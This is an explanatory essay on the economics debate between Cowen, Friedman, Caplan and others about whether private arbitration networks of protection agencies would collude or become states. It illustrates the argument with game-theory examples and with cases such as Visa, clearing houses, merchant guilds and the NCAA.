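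In 1992 Cowen had explained why such a network might stop growing. According to Caplan, he wrote that cross-border crimes are a very small part of what the American and Canadian governments deal with, so the gain from a world government that handled them would be small. Caplan applies this to cities. Agencies in Los Angeles would have many disputes with each other and few with agencies in Boston, so any network would probably be local. He thinks a rebel firm would then face one local network instead of the whole industry, and neighbouring networks of similar strength would prefer to leave each other alone.

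This makes a national tyranny less likely, but a resident of Los Angeles could still face a cartel there. How much that would matter depends on how easily people could move and whether the local cartels later combined. Cowen's only support for expecting them to combine is a reference to world history.

### Businessmen and officials

Friedman also argued that a stateless society would be safer from a seizure of power. He thinks soldiers' own beliefs are the main thing that stops a modern army from staging a coup, and he called these restraints "interior to the men with guns." The people who ran protection agencies would have such restraints too, and Friedman portrayed them as less hungry for power than government officials.

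Cowen, who had not discussed this in 1992, was sceptical. He thought businessmen and officials differ little in temperament. If voters elected businessmen to public office, he argued, including average ones who would never normally run, government would be about as tyrannical as before. On this view, the powers of the office matter more than the character of the person who holds it.

He then argued that businessmen might be the more dangerous group, because they might organise a takeover more efficiently than officials could, and they could keep the proceeds. Economists call whoever keeps what is left after a firm has paid its costs the residual claimant. An official who finds a cheaper way to collect taxes cannot usually keep the savings, but the owners of a private network could, so they have a stronger reason to try.

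The owners also have a reason for caution, because they would bear the losses from a failed coup. Friedman argues that private firms would keep the peace because fighting is expensive. The profit motive would therefore encourage a takeover mainly where resistance was weak, for example where a network had already shut out its rivals and customers had nobody else to hire. If so, the danger depends less on who runs the agencies than on whether new ones can enter the market.

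### What each side conceded

Cowen and Friedman ended the exchange closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Cowen began his rejoinder by granting that Friedman, among others, had argued persuasively that private arbitration could overcome the basic problems of social order. His case now rested mainly on collusion, and much less on the old prediction of a war of all against all. He called his conclusion "guarded pessimism", which is much weaker than claiming that government must return. Friedman had granted that a network could impose itself by force. Their disagreement was therefore about how likely this was, and neither had a way to measure it.

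Cowen's evidence about likelihood was that governments are everywhere, despite the terrible things they do. He argued that this is because government is the main form that a stable equilibrium takes. Cowen and Sutter later made the same appeal to history, which they said held regardless of exactly how governments arose. This pattern is evidence that stateless societies tend not to last, but it does not show that arbitration networks turn into governments, since conquest by an outside army could also produce it. A reader who finds Cowen's mechanism unconvincing may still think that the historical evidence counts against Friedman's view.

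### The paradox of cooperation

Cowen and Sutter (1999), in *The Costs of Cooperation*, extended the argument from protection agencies to any group that provides public goods for itself. They argued that producing a public good may require a small minority that can collude at the expense of everyone else, or a way to punish people who do not contribute. The same conditions that support public goods also support business cartels and racial discrimination. They applied this paradox to debates about economic policy, civic virtue and communitarianism as well as libertarianism.

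One sanction can serve all these purposes. Suppose twelve fishing boats share a harbour and want a light at its entrance. Each boat's share of the cost is $1,000 a year. A boat that refuses to pay can still see the light, so the other crews agree not to sell ice to anyone who has not paid. Going without ice would cost a boat $2,000 a year, so every boat pays for the light.

The crews can now refuse ice to a boat that sells its fish below an agreed price or hires sailors of a race they want to exclude. A captain who wants the best crew for his money would lose by turning good sailors away, so discrimination, like a cartel, is easier to maintain when the group can punish members who don't comply.

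The crews could use this sanction to keep the light and still fail to fix the price of fish, because a missing payment shows up in the accounts and is easier to detect than a private sale at sea. Suppose a captain could earn an extra $1,500 a year by undercutting the agreed price. The threat of losing $2,000 would stop him if the others were certain to find out, but if they had only a one in four chance of catching him, his expected loss would be $500 and he would cheat. The crews could also fix the price if the punishment were heavier, or if all the fish had to pass through one market where everyone could see the prices.

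This makes the general claim easier to defend than Cowen's claim about protection agencies. In 1999, Cowen and Sutter said that the abilities that let people provide public goods may have negative effects. Cowen had made a stronger claim in his 1994 rejoinder, that agencies unable to collude would also be unable to punish renegades. In the harbour, the crews fail to collude over prices but still punish anyone who does not pay for the light, so the stronger claim is not true of every group. Cowen's reason for thinking it is true of protection agencies is that losing access to the network would ruin an agency. A punishment that heavy could deter cheating even if the chance of detection were low.

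Stringham and the economist Jeffrey Rogers Hummel raise a different objection in Mises Daily's *If a Pure Market Economy Is So Good, Why Doesn’t It Exist?* They point out that Cowen and Sutter distinguish a community's ability to cooperate from its choice of what to cooperate on. Cowen and Sutter cite the Nazis as an example of cooperation for evil ends, and Stringham and Hummel answer that those ends cannot be explained without Nazi ideology. If leaders choose the projects that suit their own interests, as Cowen and Sutter expect, the leaders of an arbitration network would choose collusion whenever they could enforce it. But if members' beliefs about acceptable conduct also limit the choice, as Stringham and Hummel argue, a network able to collude might not do so.

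## Why shunning outlaws may be easier than shunning price-cutters

Cowen claims that a network able to punish outlaws could also punish competitors, which assumes that the two tasks are equally hard. In notes he circulated in 1993, Caplan argued that punishing outlaws is easier, because agencies would shun an outlaw without being told to.

### Two kinds of boycott

Caplan sorted boycotts by what each participant gains from taking part. In a self-interested boycott, such as refusing to serve a customer who pays with bad cheques, a shopkeeper benefits from taking part even if every other shop still accepts her cheques. In an altruistic boycott, the participant gives up a profitable deal. Caplan's example is a boycott of uncharitable people. They are as profitable to serve as generous people, so a shop that turns them away loses money, and few shops would do so without coercion or strong conviction.

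An agency that ignores arbitrators' rulings is like the customer with the bad cheques. Caplan argues that others would avoid it because dealing with outlaws is likely to get them or their employees killed. An agency that charges $320 when the others charge $440 is more like the uncharitable man. It obeys rulings, so any other agency gains by arbitrating with it. An agency that refuses to do so gives up that gain to help the whole industry keep its prices up. The refusal is "altruistic" only in the sense that it is a sacrifice for the other members of a cartel, and their customers lose by it.

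Caplan concluded that libertarians can consistently expect boycotts to stop violence but not to sustain collusion. Boycotting outlaws and boycotting price-cutters both provide a public good for the agencies, but each agency does its share in a boycott of outlaws just by looking after itself. He also thought outlaws would be easier to spot. Violence is more obvious than a discount, especially when agencies' services differ in quality and location. For example, an agency could keep its price at $440 and quietly add an extra patrol.

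Some work on repeated games supports him. Powell and Stringham describe a model by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard in which players in a prisoner's dilemma can walk away from a partner. Players who refused to deal with anyone who had cheated before did better than both opportunists and players who copied their partner's last move. They did so without a committee telling them whom to avoid.

The two boycotts look alike from outside, since in both, competitors refuse to deal with someone. Richman (2009), in *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms*, argues that a trade that shuts out cheats could therefore break American antitrust law, which treats some group boycotts as illegal regardless of their effects. He thinks the law should generally leave such arrangements alone.

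### When an outlaw cheats only some agencies

Caplan's argument assumes that each agency knows who the outlaws are. In an ordinary repeated game, a merchant knows who has cheated him but not who has cheated other merchants. According to Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* (2025), the three economists solved this problem by adding to their model a "law merchant" who keeps a record of past trades and judges disputes. Traders can then trade efficiently without each knowing everyone's history.

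Keeping a record of this kind would give the record-keeper modest power. If he notes that an agency sells cheaply, other agencies have no reason to avoid it. To get the price-cutter shunned, he would have to list it falsely as an outlaw, and any agency whose disputes with it had ended in payment would know that he was lying. In a town with twenty agencies the lie would soon come out, but it could last longer among thousands of agencies that seldom meet.

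Size is a second problem. Econlib (2007) argues that self-enforcing agreements do not scale up, citing Elinor Ostrom's case studies of people who manage a shared resource. These arrangements worked well only where the area had clear limits and the membership was fixed, because people must be able to see who breaks the rules and punish them. An outlaw agency that could move to another town, or reopen under a new name, would escape its reputation. Agencies could prevent this by keeping a fixed list of members and treating strangers with suspicion, but that would also put honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

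An agency that cheats selectively is even harder to deal with. Imagine an agency called Dorn that obeys every ruling won by the town's ten largest agencies but ignores those won by the ten smallest. The small agencies will shun Dorn, but the large ones have no such reason to, because Dorn always pays them and each would lose money by cutting it off. For them, shunning Dorn would be an altruistic boycott, like shunning a price-cutter. They might still do it for fear of being cheated next, but they could reasonably expect Dorn to keep paying agencies that can retaliate.

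Self-interest therefore protects agencies best against outlaws that cheat everybody. To protect small agencies against Dorn, the town would need a rule that everyone must shun Dorn and a penalty for those who don't. Agencies could use the same rule and penalty against a competitor.

### Coordination and the prisoner's dilemma

Caplan and Stringham later used game theory to draw the distinction, arguing that arbitration is a coordination problem and collusion is a prisoner's dilemma. The test is whether one agency would gain by breaking an agreement that everyone else keeps. The invented figures below show Able's yearly profit under an agreement with Baker to arbitrate and under an agreement to charge a high price.

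| | Able keeps the agreement | Able breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Arbitration, and Baker keeps to it** | 10 | 6 |
| **Arbitration, and Baker breaks it** | 4 | 5 |
| **High price, and Baker keeps to it** | 10 | 14 |
| **High price, and Baker breaks it** | 2 | 5 |

Able earns more by arbitrating if Baker does too, so an agreement to arbitrate needs no outside punishment. But if Baker holds the high price, Able earns more by undercutting it. Baker has the same incentive, so both cut their prices and each earns 5 instead of 10.

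The contrast weakens when the agencies deal with each other year after year. Suppose Able undercuts Baker for a year and gains 4. Baker then finds out and retaliates with low prices for a year, so Able earns 5 instead of 10. Able loses more than it gained, so the price agreement is also self-enforcing. If Baker takes two years to notice, Able gains 8 and loses 5, and the agreement fails.

A price agreement can thus hold without a network if firms discover cheating quickly, but this is true of any industry. Protection agencies are a special danger only if their network lets them enforce agreements in a way that other industries can't.

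### Why a member might stand firm against Young Guns

In 2005 Cowen and Sutter conceded that a network might be unable to fix prices at first, and argued instead that it could keep out new firms. Every member would like fewer competitors, so the members could agree not to arbitrate with the newcomer Young Guns. Such a ban is an entry barrier, which is anything that keeps a new firm from competing on equal terms with existing ones.

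By Caplan's test the ban should collapse. Able has a dispute with Young Guns and could avoid a fight by making a separate peace. If it fights, Able bears the whole burden, while every member benefits from driving Young Guns away. Cowen and Sutter admit that Able may be unwilling to fight without compensation, but they also give reasons why it may uphold the ban anyway.

First, Able would like to win. In the confrontation game, an agency gets 4 if it challenges and the other side yields, 1 if they fight, and an average of 3 from a fair arbitrator. With these ranks as payoffs, Able does better to stand firm than to arbitrate if it thinks Young Guns will yield more than two times in three. If help from other members raises Able's payoff from a fight to 2, that threshold falls to half the time.

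Young Guns has good reason to yield, because it faces every member of the network while each member faces only Young Guns. If a fight costs each side $20,000 and Young Guns has one dispute with each of ten members, fighting all ten would cost it $200,000. A cleverer newcomer would yield to nine members and fight Able every time until Able made peace. The other nine would then have to help or threaten Able.

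Cowen and Sutter add that Able's customers might leave for members that stand firm. This is a good reason for Able not to surrender to Young Guns, but a weaker reason not to arbitrate with it. A customer with a sound claim would win before a fair arbitrator, probably sooner than if the two agencies fought. The customers most likely to leave are those who expect to be in the wrong.

Their best case against Caplan is a biased arbitrator. If he rules for Able nine times in ten, Able averages 3.8, compared with 3 under a fair arbitrator. Young Guns averages 2.2, which is still better for it than yielding every time, so it would rather accept. Because nobody fights, Able has no losses to avoid by making a separate peace. Every member gains directly from treating Young Guns unfairly, so keeping out a competitor this way is in each member's own interest.

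Young Guns could offer to pay Able for fair rulings. On these payoffs, Young Guns would gain 0.8 from fair rulings and Able would lose 0.8, so no payment would leave both better off. Fair rulings may still create a surplus, because a stolen television is worth more to its owner than to the thief, and because thieves steal less when they expect to lose. The larger that surplus is, the more likely some member is to break with the others and accept such an offer.

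The difference in strength makes a fair agreement harder to sustain. *Anarchy, Monopoly, and Predation* argues that repeated dealings may stop supporting cooperation when some parties are physically stronger than others. Its example is a privately owned community whose owner profits by extorting his tenants in breach of their contracts. A new agency facing ten established ones is in a position similar to the tenants', since it can do little to punish a broken promise.

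### What expulsion has to cost

Where standing firm does cost Able something, the other members can threaten to expel it. Call the yearly saving from a separate deal with Young Guns *s*, the yearly loss from expulsion *L*, and the chance that the members will expel Able for making the deal *p*. Able obeys the ban if

*p* × *L* > *s*.

If the deal saves Able 10 and expulsion would cost it 100, Able obeys as long as it thinks the chance of expulsion is above one in ten. If expulsion would cost only 5, the threat of expulsion can't make Able obey, because even certain expulsion would cost less than the deal saves.

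The chance of expulsion, *p*, depends on whether the others find out and whether they then act. Suppose watching the arbitrators, as Cowen and Sutter suggest, gives the members an 80% chance of discovering the deal, and they expel half the offenders they discover. Then *p* is 0.4, and the ban holds if expulsion would cost more than 25. But Able and Young Guns might settle their disputes by telephone, without an arbitrator. If that cuts the chance of discovery to 10%, *p* falls to 0.05, and expulsion would have to cost more than 200.

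Caplan's notes contain the same idea in words. Any network can rely on self-interested boycotts, he wrote, but only a fairly strong one can enforce an altruistic boycott. A network is strong when its members would suffer badly outside it. He expected protection agencies to form weak networks, because an expelled agency could still patrol streets, guard buildings, walk people home and check alarms.

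If Able earned 70 of its yearly profit of 100 from such work, it would lose at most 30 by expulsion, and would obey the ban only if *p* were above one third. The division may be less clear-cut than Caplan suggests. A guard who catches a burglar has started a dispute with the burglar's agency, and a customer may want a guard whose employer can see that dispute through. An expelled agency would therefore keep more of its business in locks and alarms than in patrols that make arrests.

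### Whether the others would carry out the threat

The other agencies would lose little by expelling an outlaw, because it already ignores their arbitration rulings. But if they expelled Able for cutting prices, they would lose a partner that has kept every agreement except the ban, and they would have no peaceful way to settle disputes with it.

Suppose the disputes with an expelled Able would cost each other member 4 a year, and keeping Young Guns out is worth 3 a year to each. Once Able has made its deal, the others do better to forgive it. If Able expects this, the threat of expulsion does not deter it. The others would have a reason to expel Able if fear of the same treatment led members to keep out two more newcomers, since keeping out all three would be worth 9 a year to each of them. They might also hope to take over Able's customers.

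A network could also discipline its small members more easily than its large ones, because expelling an agency with a handful of customers creates few unsettled disputes, while expelling one that serves half the town would disrupt everyone's business. Small members who foresaw this would be wary of joining a network whose rules made expulsion easy.

Expulsion also hurts Able only if the other members then refuse to deal with it, and each of them may be tempted to make a separate peace with Able, just as Able was tempted to make one with Young Guns. The network could respond with a rule that any member that deals with an expelled agency is also expelled. If each member expects the others to enforce the rule, each gains by obeying it. Boycotting a competitor then becomes a coordination problem, as Caplan and Stringham said arbitration was.

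The political theorist Jacob Levy (1993) noticed early on that Caplan's distinction could blur in this way. In an email headed *Re: critique of Cowen*, he told Caplan that the distinction assumes several networks. If there were only one network, or a few that colluded, Levy saw no difference between a boycott that benefits the whole industry and a self-interested one. This is true for the network as a whole, but for a single member it is true only if the others would punish a separate deal. Levy still thought Caplan had won the argument, mainly because Levy expected networks to do little beyond coordinating their members.

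*illiberal anarchy* (2009), a post on the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour, draws the line in much the same place, arguing that the network becomes a state once it can declare any agency rogue and punish members that deal with it. The post grants that Caplan may be right that agencies could cooperate enough to keep the peace but not enough to impose such punishments. It also raises the concern that there is little room between these two levels of cooperation.

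Boycotting a competitor still takes more trust in other agencies than boycotting an outlaw. Suppose Able belongs to a network of twenty-one agencies, deals equally with the other twenty, and would lose 100 if all of them shunned it. Each partner is then worth 5, so if Able could gain 10 by dealing with Young Guns, it obeys the boycott if it expects more than two of the twenty to enforce it. If Able would lose only 12 from total expulsion, it obeys only if it expects at least seventeen to enforce it. An agency that would lose money or men by dealing with an outlaw shuns the outlaw even if it expects nobody else to.

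Members that defect together can still arbitrate with one another, so a large enough group can gain by leaving. How large it must be depends on the cost of expulsion. In a network of twenty-one agencies where defecting saves each member 10, an agency that leaves alone is worse off if total expulsion costs it 15. If eight leave together, each loses only thirteen of its twenty partners, at a cost of 9.75, and is better off. If total expulsion costs 100, twenty agencies would have to leave together, and the network would no longer exist.

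### Forcing a member to change its laws

The threat of expulsion could also make a member change its laws, as in Cowen and Sutter's example of an agency that must ban drugs or leave.

Levy had objected to an earlier form of this worry. Friedman had allowed that people in a stateless society might buy a ban on drugs. Levy called this a silly concession, because an agency would have to break into the homes of another agency's customers to enforce the ban on them. Levy argued that people would surely pay more to keep strangers out of their own homes than to send agents into other people's, so protecting drug users would always be profitable.

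Expulsion avoids this objection because nobody has to break into a house. The other agencies stop recognising the drug users' claims, and anyone can then rob a drug user on his way to work or the shops. His own agency can guard his home, but it cannot recover his wallet without a fight.

The others still need a reason to expel an agency that has obeyed all their rulings. Cowen and Sutter suppose that customers of the other agencies object to drugs nearby. Offsetting Behaviour adds that a few people with strong views could pay everyone else to go along. They might offer $5 off the price of protection to any customer who accepts a contract that excludes drug users.

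In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, 2,000 use drugs and the rest hardly care. If refusing to deal with the drug users costs each of the other 98,000 people $3 a year, a campaign could pay each of them $5 a year to do it, leaving them $2 better off. The campaign would cost $490,000 a year, and the blog notes that people already give large sums to churches and causes. Agencies would then shun the drug users' agency because their own customers had agreed to it, without any threat of expulsion.

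An anarchist who replied under the post thought the campaign would cost too much and probably fail. He expected communities to choose different rules, and he expected people who spent heavily on controlling their neighbours to do worse over time than people who didn't. The blogger agreed that differences between places would leave bigots less room to control others, but thought they would still have some.

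Agencies that wanted to keep prices up would find it harder to use such payments, because each established agency would rather let the others pay Able to refuse Young Guns. A church that already collects money from its members does not have this problem. A self-interested boycott can therefore serve a bad purpose, and Caplan's link between self-interest and the boycott of outlaws holds only when nobody is paying agencies to boycott someone else.

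### How much of the dilemma survives

Rearranging the expulsion condition gives *s* divided by *p* as the smallest loss from expulsion that would make a member obey. The table shows this minimum loss for four demands a network might make. The figures are invented, and different ones could change the order of the middle two.

| What the others want a member to do | Gain from disobeying (*s*) | Chance of expulsion (*p*) | Expulsion must cost more than |
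|---|---|---|---|
| Shun an agency that ignores its rulings | none | any | 0 |
| Refuse a fair deal to a newcomer | 10 | 0.4 | 25 |
| Change a law its customers like | 60 | 0.9 | 67 |
| Keep to an agreed price | 40 | 0.1 | 400 |

An agreement to change the law is easier to enforce than a price agreement because everyone can see whether a member has complied. An agency can give discounts secretly, but it cannot hide a policy of allowing drugs.

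Agencies that cannot punish competitors may still be able to punish outlaws, contrary to Cowen's original claim. They need no threat to shun an outlaw that cheats all of them, and Cowen and Sutter grant that price-fixing is harder than arbitration. But the danger in the middle rows remains. If expulsion cost a member 100, the network could keep out newcomers and dictate its members' laws, though it could not fix prices. Competition among the existing agencies would still benefit customers and might last for years.

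That competition could weaken over time, because some agencies would fail or merge and the ban would stop new ones from replacing them. With fewer agencies left, each could watch the others' prices more closely.

Keeping out newcomers also makes expulsion more costly, because an expelled member is in the same position as Young Guns. If Young Guns cannot survive outside the network, Able probably can't either. Expulsion costs less when newcomers succeed. Suppose it would cost Able 450 when the network covers the whole town, enough to enforce a price agreement on the table's figures. If outside agencies served half the town and would accept Able, expulsion would cost it about 225, and the price agreement would fail. The ban on newcomers, which requires an expulsion cost of only 25, could still hold among the remaining members.

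## What card networks, clearing houses, guilds and college sport show

A network can demand more of its members the more they would lose by being expelled. Card networks, clearing houses, merchant guilds and college sport all joined competitors who needed one another, and their histories show how often such networks colluded and what stopped them. These cases are weaker evidence about taxation, because the networks all operated alongside governments that held most of the weapons.

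### What makes a network strong

In his 1993 notes, Caplan listed six things that decide how strong a network is, and called the list preliminary.

He began with how often members deal with each other. On any day, almost every bank receives cheques drawn on almost every other bank. If twenty banks settled in pairs, they might make 190 payments a day, but through a clearing house each bank pays or receives one net sum. A member of a professional association may deal with only a few other members.

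The dealings also need to be small and similar. Visa's central computer handled hundreds of millions of nearly identical payments a month, at a cost per payment that no single bank could match. Firms that deal with each other rarely, on large and varied matters, do better with separate contracts.

A network is stronger if it owns something its members cannot supply for themselves. Visa has its computer, brand and advertising, while the American Economic Association mostly gives economists a time and place to meet. Members also need an organisation more when their rules are designed rather than inherited. Visa's rules are complex and need frequent revision, so its members need an organisation to revise them. Firms that already share customs, such as returning favours and not striking first, have less need for an organisation.

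Caplan then asked what a member could do alone. A card issuer can't do business outside a network, but a bank that left its clearing house could still take deposits and make loans. He thought tenured members of the economists' association "might just laugh" if it tried to punish them.

These five factors affect how much a member loses by expulsion. The sixth, how easily the others can see cheating, affects whether they would use the threat of expulsion. Shops in a mall all need the owner's permission to trade there, so the owner could make them raise prices together. Caplan knew of no mall where this happened, and supposed that the goods were too varied and prices changed too often for anyone to monitor them.

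He gave the factors no weights. An industry that scores high on some and low on others could therefore fit either side's prediction.

### Visa and Mastercard

Card networks are Caplan's clearest example of a strong network. For a card to work, the shop's bank must be able to collect from the cardholder's bank. A bank that launched a card alone would have to persuade millions of shops to accept it.

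Caplan and Stringham described Visa and Mastercard as non-profit corporations that financed their services with fees from thousands of member firms. Both are now owned by shareholders. The members competed vigorously with each other for cardholders, and the two networks competed with American Express and Discover. Caplan had earlier acknowledged that antitrust law might explain the competition within each network, since Visa could end up in court if it set one interest rate for all its banks. He thought competition between networks did not depend on antitrust law.

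The lawsuits over these networks suggest that it did. Visa's Bylaw 2.10(e) ended the membership of any bank that issued American Express or Discover cards, and Mastercard adopted a similar policy. The U.S. Department of Justice (2002) argued on appeal that both networks did this to thwart competition from those two rivals. They made no such rule against each other, so a bank that issued Visa cards was free to issue Mastercard too (Pindyck, 2007, *Governance, Issuance Restrictions, And Competition In Payment Card Networks*). The government sued in 1998. The trial court ruled against the exclusionary rules in 2001, and an appeal court upheld the ruling in 2003, according to the citations in Emch and Thompson. In 2004 MBNA, then one of the largest card issuers, agreed to issue American Express cards.

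The card networks' ban on issuing rival cards worked in the same way as Cowen and Sutter's ban on dealing with Young Guns. Each bank might have gained by issuing a rival's card, but did not because the network would have expelled it. Expulsion would have been ruinous, and a bank cannot hide a card that it has to advertise. Both terms of the expulsion condition were therefore high, and the ban held until a court struck it down.

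The trial court rejected the government's other charge, that banks that helped run both Visa and Mastercard had weakened competition between the two networks. It found that each network's board had often supported efforts to win business from the other network. The banks that ran Visa and Mastercard thus kept competing among themselves while shutting others out, the halfway position Cowen and Sutter described in 2005.

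Members of each network did share one price, the interchange fee that a shop's bank pays the cardholder's bank when a customer pays by card. The network sets a standard rate. National Bancard challenged Visa's fee in court in the 1980s. According to Frankel's *The Economic Effects of Interchange Fees*, the court accepted Visa's argument that the system could not exist without the fee, and considered the fee beneficial as long as banks did not have to use Visa's own processing network. An appeal court agreed. Without a standard fee, thousands of banks would have to bargain with one another in pairs. But the fee is also a price that competitors set together and that shops ultimately help to pay. Judges later disagreed about how much power the network had. The court in the National Bancard case had accepted that cards compete in a single market with every other way of paying, but the court in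 the government's case rejected this.

Courts had sometimes ruled against outsiders. *The Persistence of Antitrust Controversy and Litigation in Credit Card Networks* (2006) lists several earlier suits. In one, an Arkansas bank wanted to issue both cards that became Visa and Mastercard. It won at trial in 1972, but an appeal court reversed the ruling a year later. In another, the owner of Discover tried to issue Visa cards. It also won at trial, but an appeal court reversed the main part of the ruling in 1994.

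### Clearing houses before 1913

Card networks have always operated under antitrust law, so their history cannot show how they would behave without it. American clearing houses are a better test, because many were founded before Congress passed the first federal antitrust statute in 1890.

Caplan and Stringham draw on Gary Gorton and Donald Mullineaux, who described how clearing houses controlled their members. A bank had to prove it had enough capital, pay an admission fee and submit to regular audits. The clearing house fined banks that broke its rules and could expel them. Expulsion was a warning to the public that the bank's notes and deposits might not be safe.

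That warning weakens Caplan's earlier claim that a bank could carry on most of its business without its clearing house. Suppose clearing brings in a tenth of a bank's profit. If expulsion meant only that the bank had to clear its own cheques, it would lose at most that tenth. But if half its depositors took expulsion as a sign of trouble and withdrew their money, the bank could fail. A network that certifies its members can have more power over them than the value of its service would suggest. An arbitration network would also certify its members, since customers could use its list of agencies to see which ones obey rulings.

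Caplan and Stringham found some attempts at collusion in network industries, a few of them successful for a time, but judged them no more common or successful there than elsewhere. They think the banks' ability to leave kept clearing houses in check, and cite the Suffolk system as an example. In the early nineteenth century each American bank issued its own paper money, and the Suffolk Bank of Boston ran a club that redeemed the notes of other banks in the region. Some members found its rules too strict and its manner high-handed. Discontent led to a rival, the Bank of Mutual Redemption, and many of the Suffolk's clients moved to it when it opened in 1858.

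Nobody outside the club had to order the change. *A theory of self-enforcing monetary constitutions with reference to the Suffolk System* treats the system, which it dates from 1825 to 1858, as an arrangement that its own members upheld. But the rival arrived 33 years after the system began. An unhappy bank still needed someone to redeem its notes, so it could not leave until enough other banks were ready to support an alternative. Customers of an arbitration network would be protected slowly if they had to wait that long for a rival, although the complaints about the Suffolk may have become serious only in the later years.

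Caplan also pointed out that the United States had no national clearing house until the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 created one by law. He guessed that local clearing houses had settled with each other through bilateral contracts, but said he did not know. If he is right, the case supports his view that arbitration networks would remain local, but it does not show how a local network would treat a newcomer in its own town.

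### Merchant guilds

A medieval merchant who carried goods to a foreign city risked having its prince seize them. Merchants formed guilds partly to protect themselves by boycotting princes who did this. Caplan and Stringham cite the guilds as evidence that arbitration enforces itself. Cowen and Sutter draw the opposite conclusion, using a 1994 paper by Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast.

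According to that paper, the boycott became harder to keep up as it took effect. Suppose a prince can seize a cargo worth 30 and plans ten years ahead. When a hundred merchants visit his city, each adds only 1 a year to his tolls. Robbing a merchant who then never returns gains the prince 30 and costs him 10, so he does it. Now suppose that all but ten merchants stay away. Goods are scarce, and each remaining merchant is worth 6 a year to the prince, or 60 over ten years, so he will not rob any of them. The other merchants know this, and each can now profit by returning. If enough of them do, the prince hardly suffers for the original theft.

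The guild therefore threatened to expel members who broke the boycott, and membership had to be valuable enough for expulsion to hurt. Cowen and Sutter write that once merchants had organised to protect themselves, their guilds often restricted entry to benefit existing members.

This is a serious problem for Caplan's claim that agencies would shun thieves without being told to. The prince was a thief, and merchants still had to be threatened before they would stay away from him. The same could happen with Dorn, the agency that ignores rulings won by small agencies. As more agencies refuse to deal with Dorn, it has more reason to treat its remaining partners well, and they have less reason to leave. An agency that cannot stop its clients from robbing everyone would be different, because having fewer partners does not make it safer to deal with.

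Cowen and Sutter do not say how many guilds restricted entry, what ended the restrictions, or how much the restrictions depended on the threat of expulsion rather than on privileges granted by princes. An arbitration network would have no ruler to grant it such privileges.

### College football

A college cannot sell tickets to a football game without an opponent. In 1984 the United States Supreme Court made this point about the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), the body that governs most American college sport: "What the NCAA and its member institutions market in this case is competition itself."

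Colleges formed the NCAA in the early 1900s to reduce violence in football. It wrote the rules, helped to arrange games and identified colleges that broke the rules. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Roger Noll on Antitrust and the NCAA*, the economist Roger Noll says that college sport had become professional by the late nineteenth century. Teams paid their costs and divided the remaining takings among the players, and each year Yale gave one recruit the right to sell concessions at its games. The NCAA tried for about fifty years to end such payments, but Noll says that it never enforced its rules and that the leading teams of the 1920s and 1930s were semi-professional in practice.

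In 1950 a motion to expel seven colleges from the NCAA for breaking its rules won a majority of votes but not the two-thirds it needed. Members were evidently reluctant to lose opponents for doing what many others were doing. Cowen and Sutter report that in 1952 members approved measures to punish colleges that paid players. That year the NCAA also asked its members not to play the University of Kentucky's basketball team, and Kentucky had to cancel its season.

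For fifty years, colleges could agree on rules of play and keep to a schedule but could not limit players' pay, because payments were easy to hide and few members wanted to punish anyone. That failure counts against Cowen's original claim. But the association that ran the games later acquired the power to punish, while many of its members were the same. Football remained safer than it might have been, and players' pay stayed limited to tuition, room and board for decades.

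In *The NCAA: A Cartel in Sheepskin Clothing*, Blair and Wang (2021) call this collusion among buyers, in which employers who should compete for workers agree to hold wages down. They contrast the players' position with that of the NCAA's president, who received $2.7 million in 2018. Cowen and Sutter cite research finding that enforcement also made the major football teams less evenly matched. They add that a rival association, the National Association of Intercollegiate Athletics, did nothing to loosen the limits, although Caplan and Stringham had suggested that competing networks would restrain collusion.

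Some economists deny that the NCAA is a cartel. They argue that spectators value amateur sport, so a college that paid its players would gain an advantage but damage the product that all colleges sell. The argument resembles Visa's defence of its interchange fee and has the same weakness, which is that those who say the common price is necessary also benefit from it.

Courts did more than defecting colleges to end the limits. In the 1984 case the Supreme Court struck down the NCAA's restrictions on televised games but approved of its rules protecting amateurism. In *NCAA v. Alston*, in June 2021, the court unanimously held that the association could not limit benefits related to education. In June 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that allowed colleges to pay athletes directly, up to a yearly limit, initially about $20.5 million per college. Colleges still limit pay together, but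 at a much higher level and under a court's supervision.

### Many small competitors

Friedman expected about 10,000 agencies in the United States and thought so many firms would find it hard to conspire. Barry, Hatfield and colleagues argue in *Not from Concentrate* (2023) that this reasoning fails where rivals have to work together. In their model, firms refuse to deal with anyone who cuts prices and reward others who also refuse, so no central body has to expel anyone.

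Small firms may be the easiest to discipline by refusing to deal with them. Suppose buyers and sellers of houses choose their estate agents at random. An agent with 40% of a town's clients will deal with another firm in 60% of her sales, while an agent with 1% will do so in 99% of hers. The smaller agent would lose almost all her business if the other firms shunned her. Similarly, a protection agency with one customer in 10,000 would have to settle nearly all its disputes with other agencies. Dividing the industry into smaller firms would therefore make each one more dependent on the rest.

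Barry and colleagues describe three American markets where many firms compete but prices hardly vary. Estate agents charged 6% commission for decades, even after the internet made it much easier for buyers and sellers to find each other. Between 2001 and 2016, more than 96% of medium-sized companies going public paid their banks a fee of exactly 7%. More than fifty dealers traded Apple's shares on Nasdaq, yet the Justice Department found that Nasdaq dealers had colluded on prices for years. William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 Nasdaq stocks and found that dealers avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more when it could have been 12.5 cents.

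The Justice Department's account of Nasdaq matches the model most closely. Small dealers relied heavily on their peers, and the industry adopted rules that used this reliance to stop them from undercutting. The model's fit with the other two markets is less certain. Barry and colleagues make no causal claim about any particular market, and some economists deny that banks collude over share sales. But a federal jury found in October 2023 that the National Association of Realtors and several large brokerages had conspired to keep commissions high.

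These markets weaken the defence that contracts between pairs of agencies would be too loose to support a boycott. But rivals in these markets can see each other's prices, and protection agencies may not be able to. Nasdaq dealers posted their quotes on a screen, and a company that sells shares publishes the fee it pays. Two agencies that arbitrate over a stolen television need not know what the other's customer pays for protection.

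### Which cases each side chose

Caplan and Stringham called their survey preliminary and said that a full comparison of network industries with others was beyond their paper. They argued that if Cowen were right, the difference between the two groups would be too large to miss. Cowen and Sutter replied in a note that their critics had looked at industries "of their own choosing". Cowen and Sutter's own two examples, the guilds and the NCAA, were both networks that had colluded. Neither side listed all network industries and counted how many had colluded.

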